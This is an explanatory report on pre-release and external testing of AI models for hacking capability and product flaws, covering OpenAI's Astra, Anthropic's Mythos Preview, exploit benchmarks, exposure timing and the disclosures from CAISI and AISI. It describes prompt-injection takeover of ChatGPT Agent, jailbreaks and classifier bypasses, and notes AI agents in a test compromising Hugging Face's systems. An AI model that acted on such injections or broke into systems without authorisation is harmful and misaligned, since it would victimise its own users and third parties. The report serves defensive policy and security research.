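# Finding dangerous cyber capabilities in AI before release, and the case for outside testing

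## What is being looked for, when, and by whom

Some AI models can now break into computer systems. They can read a program's code, find a flaw its makers missed, and write software that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. Developers learn how strong this skill is in a new model mainly by testing for it. Pre-release testing takes place before the general public can use the model by subscription, through a programming interface or by download. Developers, governments and security researchers disagree about when to test and who should do it, and some doubt that holding a model back is wise.

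On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, about a new, unreleased model called Astra. A few days of internal tests had shown a large advance in programming and hacking, and the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its written policy on severe risks. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would bring in government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

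OpenAI took until 1 September to determine that Astra met the Critical threshold, the company reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In sessions led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and linked them so that opening a single web file was enough to run commands on the computer. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra but limited its most advanced hacking functions to selected users. Much of the argument about pre-release testing is about whether those 27 days began too late and what outsiders could have added to them.

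### The model as a weapon and the model as a target

A dangerous cyber capability is something a model can do that would substantially help an attacker. Anthropic found one in early 2026, when its model Claude Mythos Preview could on its own discover and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in major operating systems and web browsers. The people at risk are the users of those browsers, most of whom may never have used Claude.

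A product vulnerability is a flaw in the AI product itself that lets someone misuse it, defeat its safeguards or take control of it. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to forward the user's email to a stranger. This attack is called a prompt injection, and if the assistant complies, the victim is its own user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, lists Astra's hacking ability and its resistance to prompt injection under separate headings.

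A company can often fix a vulnerability in its AI product by itself, by retraining the model, adding a filter or removing a permission, and its customers benefit. A dangerous capability needs a different remedy because the skill that finds a software flaw for an attacker also finds it for the software's owner. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes methods for removing such skills from a model as still largely experimental. A developer can control who uses the capability, but the lasting repair is to fix the flaws in the browsers and operating systems themselves. Their makers need time to do this, and the head start provides it. The head start is the interval between defenders learning of a capability and attackers getting it.

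People confuse product vulnerabilities with dangerous capabilities partly because of jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak is a product vulnerability, but its importance depends on what the model can do. Someone trying to break into networks would gain little from jailbreaking a model that cannot hack, but might get a working browser attack from jailbreaking Astra.

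The danger does not always require a malicious user. OpenAI counts unauthorised action by the model itself as a separate route to harm. One example came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not one of those agents.

### Where developers draw the line

A threshold is a level of danger, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises to do something more. To set one for hacking, developers start from threat modelling: they work out who might attack, which steps the attack would need, and at which step help from a model would matter most. The Frontier Model Forum sorts the resulting thresholds into four types. Some use the computing power spent on training, which is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. Some use an estimate of the risk itself, which is what everyone wants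 to know and very hard to calculate. Others name a capability, or an outcome such as the takeover of a company network. Most of the Forum's members chose capabilities. In paraphrase, the Forum recorded these among their thresholds:

| Developer | What crosses the line |
|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person can find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Anthropic | The model greatly strengthens or automates sophisticated destructive attacks |
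| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks is large enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | The model breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish, exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or enables fraud on an economy-wide scale |
| Microsoft ("Critical") | A low-skilled person can find and exploit major flaws, or an expert team can carry out new attacks on hardened targets |
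| OpenAI ("Critical") | The model attacks many hardened systems through zero-days, or runs whole new attacks, without human guidance |

Two recurring worries are that a model will let amateurs do what only experts could do before, and that it will carry out an attack with no human involved. Nearly every framework also mentions zero-days. But the wording is open to interpretation. The Forum concedes that its members have no agreed measure of "significant" or "meaningful" help, and that no single test is likely to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Most frameworks also don't address how much a model might help the most skilled state hackers, who could do the most harm.

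Companies differ in what they require when a model crosses a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical one also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Some of the most important decisions have been made outside these rules. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos Preview to the public as an example of what happens when a model crosses a threshold. But Anthropic states that the decision did not stem from its policy's requirements. The company based it on a judgment about the model's capabilities.

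### From the training run to mass use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Understanding the disputes over testing requires a finer division, because selected outsiders can get access to a model before the public does, and some problems appear only after months of public use.

Developers can test a model during training, and change or stop the training if the results are alarming. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model along the way and keeps a "helpful only" version, without safeguards, that its staff use in some of the risk tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the company's latest models. OpenAI held back its largest planned run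 for longer, and restarted it on 28 August. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

Internal use begins when the developer's staff and systems start using the model. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. This was the company's first such review. At this stage a developer can still retrain the model, cut its access to tools and networks, or shelve it. But the capability already exists inside a company connected to the internet, and anyone who stole the model's files would have it too.

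The developer may next offer trusted access, which gives selected organisations, usually defenders, early or fuller access. Anthropic stopped at this stage with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small number of partners for defensive work. OpenAI restricted only part of a model, reserving Astra's advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and then for Daybreak Blue, a wider programme for defenders. At this stage, a developer can still withdraw access or postpone the public release while partners fix what they find. Choosing partners is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fake credentials and that small organisations may lack the staff to pass strict vetting.

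A developer's control over a model after release depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten filters, close accounts or switch the model off. The developer loses these options if it releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters or monitoring. The downloaded model keeps any tendency to refuse requests that the developer trained into it, but Zhang points out that users can train this away unobserved. They can also copy the files and pass them on, so deleting the original does not withdraw the model.

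Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, went through both kinds of release. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights if the result had been bad enough. TechInformed reported that the company later released them, which cannot be undone.

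Once a hosted model is in use at scale, its developer can see what very large numbers of people try to do with it, which no laboratory can. The developer can spot suspicious patterns across accounts and respond to reports of new jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards can weaken as attackers find new ways around them, so the developer also has to keep up. It can close the account of someone who has used the model to write an attack, but the attack will still exist.

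### How testers measure hacking ability

The easiest tests to run are question sets, many of them multiple choice, on what a model knows about security. A computer can grade thousands of answers and run the same test on the next model. Scores can be misleading if a model saw the answers in training, which testers call contamination, and good models eventually score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

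Exploit tasks require a model to produce a working attack instead of an answer. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. CAISI describes the scoring as a ladder. On the lower rungs, the model reaches the flawed code and crashes the program. Higher up, it reads and writes memory it should not be able to access and controls the order in which the program runs its instructions. At the top, it can run any code. Contamination is a problem here as well. After Astra scored 100%, OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

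A cyber range is a simulated computer network where attacks can do no harm. AISI uses ranges to test whether a model can sustain a long attack, and narrower tasks to measure individual skills. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The range is easier to attack than a real company in several respects: the model starts with a foothold inside, no defenders respond, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers deliberately left a route through. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces a harder range, Zero Energy, whose designers planted no route and put the network through a security review.

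In expert red-teaming, security specialists work with the model directly and follow up whatever looks promising. They can find things that no one thought to put in a benchmark, but another team might find something different. Uplift trials measure how much the model helps people by comparing a group that attempts a task with it to a comparable group that uses ordinary tools such as a search engine. Zhang cites an example from biology, in which novices with AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. The result of such a trial depends heavily on who takes part and how long they get.

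Most of these tests are meant to measure the most a model can do. This requires elicitation, which means giving the model hacking tools, better instructions, more computing time and more attempts. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten tries, so a tester who stopped after the first few could easily have reported that the model could not complete it. Developers have no standard way of eliciting capabilities, so their published scores are hard to compare.

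For the same reason, testers measure capability with the safeguards off. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. If a model refuses to write an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. An attacker with a good jailbreak or a stolen copy could get around the refusal and use whatever skill the model has. CAISI therefore had the system-level safeguards of closed American models disabled for its comparison with Kimi K3, and AISI did the same with Astra.

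Separate tests check whether the safeguards hold, with people and programs trying to break through them. On OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that the model doesn't refuse still have to pass the company's filters and monitoring. A news report that a model "can take over a company network" is usually based on a test with safeguards off, and does not describe what an ordinary subscriber would get. With open weights, the difference between the test results and what users can get nearly disappears, because a determined user can remove the safeguards.

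### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff do most of the testing. They know how the model works and can start during training, but the Frontier Model Forum admits that they may share their organisation's blind spots. External testers are government institutes, nonprofits or firms outside the developer. Government bodies such as CAISI and AISI can compare models from rival companies on the same tasks. Specialist security firms bring methods and experience from other clients. Many developers also run bounty programmes, which pay independent researchers to report flaws, but these programmes mostly find product vulnerabilities and often start only after release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, some of them governmental, and used their findings in its risk assessment.

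People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Supporters of pre-release testing argue that finding a capability early gives defenders a head start and spares the company a worse discovery later, and that outsiders should do some of the testing. Others object that testing at release is too late, because a model that can hack is dangerous as soon as it exists on its developer's computers. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. Still others argue that delaying release does harm, because an early release gives many more defenders access to the model and exposes problems that no test team would have found.

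## Why the public gains when a capability is found before release

The public-interest case for looking early rests on four premises:

1. A release is hard to reverse.
2. An attacker has to get in only once, while defenders have to repair a great many systems.
3. Repairs take time.
4. Much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the product.

If all four hold, the public is better off when somebody finds a dangerous capability before release, because defenders can make some of their repairs before attackers have the model. The public gains this benefit even if the developer doesn't cancel the release or delay it for long.

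### Who makes the argument

Researchers made this case before any model could hack well. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed offensive hacking among the capabilities developers should test for, and suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before deployment. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that safeguards on a deployed model can fail, and that a model's abilities soon spread to people no regulator can reach. They suggested that developers might hold back the weights of a dangerous model until they could show that releasing it was safe, much as a security researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet while the affected company prepares a patch. They were arguing from forecasts,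 since they thought that no deployed model yet posed severe risks to public safety.

Governments have since begun testing models before release. CAISI announced in May 2026 that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate models "before they are publicly available", and that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Its director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications". Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, described this as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation. But Fall's claim is narrower than the argument above. CAISI wants the government to know what upcoming models can do, but it did not promise in its announcement to give anyone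 time to patch vulnerabilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it tests leading systems before and after launch "to keep the public safe". Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the institute assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti suggested that Britain does not require prior approval for AI as it does for medicines. Narayan answered that AI was more like the internet, and that most regulators would check compliance after release. The British government therefore accepts the case for testing early, but has not made release conditional on what AISI finds.

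*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, calls testing at release "likely a necessary measure for responsibly developing and deploying powerful AI", though not a sufficient one. METR says this even though it thinks developers rely too much on such testing, given that a model can do harm while it is still inside the company.

### A release is hard to take back

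How hard it is to recall a dangerous model depends on how it was released. Nobody can recall open weights, so releasing one that way creates what AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Weights can also leak when a developer means to share them with only a few people. Anderljung and colleagues report that Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms.

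METR notes that switching off a hosted model would stop outsiders from misusing it through the developer's service. In that respect, a hosted release is easier to undo than training, because a trained model is still worth stealing even if no one can subscribe to it. But the developer can't recover what people have already taken from the model, including exploits that attackers have written with it and answers that a competitor can use to train another model, a practice called distillation. In 2023 a Stanford team tried to recreate ChatGPT this way for less than $600. Three years later, *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, published in the law and security journal Just Security, named distillation as part of the reason Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months.

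### Why defenders need the time

An attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose a company runs 20 machines, and each independently has a 95% chance of being fully patched. The chance that all 20 are fully patched is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an attacker who can try them all will probably find a way in.

The saying is less true once the attacker is inside. Taking over a company network requires many steps, and a defender who notices one of them may be able to stop the rest. Attackers have also historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered flaws, according to Just Security. Their more lasting advantage is that they can write an exploit once and use it wherever the flaw remains, while defenders have to repair every affected machine.

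The maker of the software first has to write a fix. Researchers who report a flaw privately commonly allow 90 days for this before they publish the details. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, measured how long fixes take in practice. It sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws on to software makers. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. The makers of Chrome were much quicker, at 36 to 45 days in 2026.

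Then the owners of the machines have to install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research on companies in which a patch for software on users' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Unpatched machines are at risk during this time, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong. Claude Mythos Preview has turned public browser patches into working attacks within hours. If defenders install their patches before such a model is public, their machines are still exposed until the patches are installed, but most attackers have weaker tools.

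### People who never signed up

As METR observes, testing before sale is normal for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk is to the customer. A customer who distrusts a car's brakes can buy a different car. A model that can hack puts other people at risk. A hospital that has never used the model may still run a browser with a flaw the model can find. The hospital can't opt out of that risk, and it has no say over the release date.

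Some of these bystanders can't easily protect themselves. Just Security singles out schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford the best defences or that depend on old systems with no patches. Even without a patch, more notice could give the owners of those systems time to disconnect or replace them.

The developer collects the revenue from an early release but bears only part of the losses when criminals use the model to attack strangers. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and Anderljung and colleagues appealed to externalities in arguing for limits on AI developers. A company that considered only its own finances would test less and release sooner than the public would want. Many companies do better, out of conscience or fear of lawsuits, but a hospital that might be attacked has no way to check. This is the main reason to treat testing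 as a public matter and not just quality control.

### Counting the days of exposure

A simple formula shows how the timing works. Let D be the date on which testers discover the capability, P the number of days defenders then need to protect their systems, R the release date, and A the number of days attackers need to put the released model to use. Defenders finish on day D + P and attackers are ready on day R + A, so

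exposure = max(0, D + P − R − A)

The "max" is there because exposure can't be negative. If defenders finish first, it is zero.

Suppose that P is 90 days and A is 10, and count the release as day 0:

| Capability discovered | Systems protected | Attackers ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before release | Day 30 | Day 10 | 20 days |
| 30 days before release | Day 60 | Day 10 | 50 days |
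| 30 days after release | Day 120 | Day 10 | 110 days |

With these numbers, finding the capability 80 days before release would eliminate the exposure. Each day of delay after that adds a day of exposure. In the bottom row, attackers are ready 20 days before defenders learn of the problem.

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured P or A for a whole model. Ninety days is the usual deadline for fixing a single known flaw, but defenders who learn that a model can break into browsers still have to find the flaws it would find, which could take a long time unless they have the model too. Ten days for A is also a guess. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that entered the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of becoming public, and the median flaw took 2 to 5 days. But the sample includes only flaws that attackers chose to use and could use quickly,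 and the researchers found no source attributing a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. For many attackers, A may be far longer than ten days.

A single value for P also hides a lot of variation. Flaws differ in how hard they are to patch and how much they interest attackers, as *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) acknowledges of its own simulation, and organisations differ in their staff, tools and testing. If defenders instead repair systems at an even pace over the 90 days, and each exposed day is weighted by the share of systems still unprotected, the three cases in the table come to about 2, 14 and 65 days of full exposure. Moving the discovery from 30 to 60 days before release then cuts exposure by more than four-fifths, compared with three-fifths under the simpler formula. In practice, repairs slow down towards the end and some machines never get the patch, so some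 exposure remains however early the warning comes.

### What else an early finding allows

The benefits described so far assume that the developer keeps the release date fixed and only passes the result on. The developer could respond more strongly by not deploying the model or by changing the deployment plan, both of which Shevlane and colleagues considered in 2023.

The simplest change is to postpone R. In the middle row of the table, a 50-day delay would eliminate the exposure. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time for testing and stronger safeguards, while selected security partners got access in controlled environments. By the formula, a two-week delay can shorten the exposure by at most 14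 days.

Safeguards lengthen A because an attacker who first has to find a jailbreak, or open a new account after every ban, takes longer to reach a working attack. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI and the companies using test findings to strengthen safeguards, including those for cyber tasks. If this raised A from 10 days to 30, discovery 60 days before release would leave no exposure. Safeguards work poorly for open-weight models. When AISI tested one, DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

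Warnings can shorten P, if people act on them. On 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two British ministers told the country's businesses that models were becoming able to do work that had "previously required rare expertise", and pointed to AISI's tests (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). The communications regulator Ofcom also wrote to operators of essential services, referring them to AISI's evaluation and saying it would contact them to review their progress (Black, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told leaders that the timeline was "not years, it is months". The Record reported a more concrete step by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which now makes federal agencies determine whether certain flaws need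 patching in less than three days.

Attackers also read public warnings. METR compares the problem to reporting a zero-day, where responsible disclosure doesn't mean announcing the flaw immediately. A developer can tell the makers of the affected software first.

A developer can also give defenders trusted access to the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends matching the access to the danger. Weak capabilities can be open to everyone, while the strongest would be limited to a few closely vetted defenders, though the report says there should always be some. When access has to be limited, it suggests favouring organisations whose security work protects others, such as software suppliers. This choice matters a great deal because one repaired browser protects every hospital that installs the update. Shutting out all defenders could backfire, because adversaries may steal a comparable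 model, build one, or use an open model that is just behind the frontier.

### What has to be true

How early D falls depends on how good the tests are. If testers miss the capability, defenders are in the position shown in the bottom row of the table or a worse one, and they may have put off repairs because of a reassuring result. AISI found that changing how much computing a model may use in a test changes how capable it appears. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An attacker with a bigger budget than the testers could find what they missed.

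The formula also assumes that defenders start work on the day of discovery. If they hear about the capability 60 days before release but begin work only on release day, they finish on day 90 and the exposure is 80 days, the same as if nobody had found the capability before release. This is a realistic possibility. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that some 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. Those data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so the surge doesn't explain the slow repair. But slow repair also leaves plenty of room for improvement. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI may be most valuable to defenders where it speeds up repair, since much real-world exploitation relies on flaws that are already known.

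Finally, the hospital's exposure depends on when attackers can first get the capability from anyone, so if another company releases an equally capable model sooner, R becomes that company's release date. Suppose testers find the capability 60 days before the planned release, but a rival releases its model 40 days before that date. The exposure rises from 20 days to 60, and the first developer can't reduce it by postponing its own launch.

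Open-weight rivals have been only months behind closed models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a closed model released that February. AISI put the gap between leading open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It described this gap as preparation time for defenders. Whether that is enough time depends mostly on P. If defenders learn of a capability four months before an open-weight rival offers it, and A is still 10 days, they finish in time when P is 90 days but are exposed for about 50 days when P is 180.

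The developer of the leading model has more reason to test early when a competitor is catching up quickly. By finding out what its own model can do, it can warn defenders about what the competitor's model will soon be able to do. A long delay is harder to justify in this situation because the developer can't control when the competitor releases its model.

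## Why companies gain when outsiders test their products early

Companies have a more direct interest in finding vulnerabilities in their products than in finding dangerous capabilities. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital bears most of the loss, but if they take over an AI agent working for a paying customer, the customer blames the company that sold it and may leave. Companies employ their own security staff, so it isn't obvious that they also need outside testers. The best public evidence on this question comes from 2025, when CAISI and AISI tried to break products and safeguards made by OpenAI and Anthropic.

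### What government testers found in 2025

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that credits the testers with helping to find security problems and refers readers to the two companies for details. Almost all public information about the flaws therefore comes from the companies whose products had them, and those companies chose what to disclose.

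The most serious problem that either company described was in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker could combine them with a prompt injection to take over the agent, control the computer systems it could reach during that session, and impersonate the customer on other websites where they were logged in. The full attack worked about half the time, which is often enough to be useful to a criminal who can try it on many people. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

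CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used that access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked a version that was already public. The episode is therefore better evidence for outside testing than for early testing. CAISI might have found the flaws before the launch if it had started its attacks earlier. OpenAI dates the work to July 2025, the month it launched the product, so the exposure probably lasted weeks at most.

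In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and it continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The problems included universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, and product settings that let harmful material in or out without a moderation check. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but finding them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user first.

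Anthropic let both institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations for harmful requests and answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways the testers got past early versions, including false annotations and disguised text. The company patched some of these flaws individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a broader weakness, so Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard.

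| Finding | Testers | When | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a ChatGPT Agent session | CAISI | After release | Fix within one business day |
| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | AISI | May to August 2025, before and after two launches | Product fixes, changes to enforcement, further training of filters |
| Several ways past Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and AISI | Some before release, some after | Patches and one redesign; no repair times given |

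Anthropic doesn't say whether the jailbreak that led to the redesign came before or after release. The timing matters because a redesign should be easier before launch. Neither company says how often the testers found nothing, so it is hard to estimate how much a typical round of testing is worth.

A clean result from outside testers also has limited value for some kinds of flaw. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reports that OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Testers can find specific injections and help the company block them, but they can't certify that an agent is immune.

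### Why a company's own staff miss flaws

Before CAISI and AISI looked, OpenAI had put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns. VentureBeat reported that FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI also criticised the design because the protections relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use. If that monitoring failed, much of the remaining protection might fail too.

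People who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. They may also share beliefs about which flaws matter. CAISI nearly made this kind of mistake too when it first concluded that the two flaws it had found were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. Its team included specialists in both conventional security and AI agents, and eventually worked out that hijacking the agent would get an attacker past those protections. A conventional security engineer working alone might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and an AI specialist might never have found them. The mix of skills therefore probably mattered as much as independence did, and a company could hire people with those skills itself.

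A company's own testers have difficulty escaping the pressure of its launch schedule. A tester who finds a serious problem a week before launch makes trouble for colleagues, and may be tempted to call the problem minor. The public evidence that this happens at AI companies is indirect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. In older industries, people in these roles are supposed to resist commercial pressure. A company without them has more need for an outside tester who doesn't care about the launch date.

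Stelling and colleagues also checked whether the companies promised open-ended testing, meaning a search for kinds of danger not already on the company's list. All 12 scored between 0 and 10%. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, indicated that their red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding them.

These scores measure promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit because its policy didn't commit it to continue. The assessment also predates the February 2026 version of that policy. And the question was about new categories of risk, so a company could score zero while letting testers search freely for new hacking flaws. Even so, it is striking that no company commits to a search of this kind. The CAISI attack involved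 both software security and AI safety, which are usually treated separately, so a team that only worked through a list for one of them could easily have missed it.

Governments may also know things that companies don't. Intelligence agencies watch foreign hackers and can't share everything they learn, but a government tester with the right clearance could use that information to decide what to try. Anthropic credits its government partners with expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The advantage is plausible, but neither company attributes any particular finding to classified information, and discovering the flaws they describe seems to have depended more on skill than on secret information.

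The outside testers needed a great deal of help from the companies. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. Anthropic showed testers the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could see how close each attempt came to succeeding. OpenAI notes that the access it gave AISI revealed some failures that ordinary attackers would have had much more trouble finding. Those failures were presumably less urgent, but a patient attacker can eventually find some of what a well-informed tester finds quickly, and companies would rather the tester found them first.

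### When customers can't do without the product

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent quickly because it controlled the running product. Repairs are harder once hospitals, banks and utilities have built a product into their daily work, because a fix has to reach all of them, including those with old versions or their own modified copies. Withdrawing the product in the meantime would interrupt the work that depends on it. A hospital that schedules operations with an AI agent might sensibly prefer to keep using a flawed agent than go without one for a week. If testers find the flaw before anyone adopts the product, the company can fix it without having to update customers' copies or interrupt their work.

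Two cases from 2026 illustrate the difference by analogy. HAWK is a cryptographic scheme and PHP is a programming language. Neither is an AI product, although researchers used AI to find or exploit the flaws in both.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website is authentic. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers and had entered it in a NIST selection process, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then a researcher at Anthropic, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack that cut the effective key length in half. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would have restored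 the original security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and with bigger keys it could no longer compete with other schemes.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the NIST process the next day, after confirming the result, according to The Hacker News (2026). No website had to change anything, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

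The case is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because HAWK's designers had known about the weakness for weeks and NIST's process is meant to invite attacks. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that other researchers had already come close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The designers would probably have learned of the weakness soon without Claude. But the case does show how little harm a serious flaw can do when somebody finds it before adoption.

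PHP ran some 70% of websites and had contained security flaws for more than a decade (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). Researchers had noticed several bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. The small team of maintainers knew about one of them (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). In 2026 a group called Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks and reported them to the PHP Foundation. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

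PHP's maintainers lost control of when the flaws became public. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to 17 October. On 20 October, a post about the flaws leaked on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and the PHP team released emergency fixes the next day. Until then, the official advice was to take websites down, according to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), a developer's account of the emergency. Following that advice meant causing some of the disruption that an attack might have caused. Stopgaps existed, but *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a PHP developer's warning that only an update would really solve the problem. It also quotes the security firm Malwarebytes, which told readers that any site in maintenance mode that day might be down as a precaution.

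The fixes then had to reach everyone, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. Deniz and his colleagues secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours, but they already had a list of which servers ran which version and tools to update them automatically. Owners of some older, unsupported versions got only source code changes, which someone still had to build into a working update. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs in old home routers, storage devices and company appliances. He thought owners could update most of these later if the devices weren't exposed to untrusted networks. Many owners probably don't know that these devices contain PHP.

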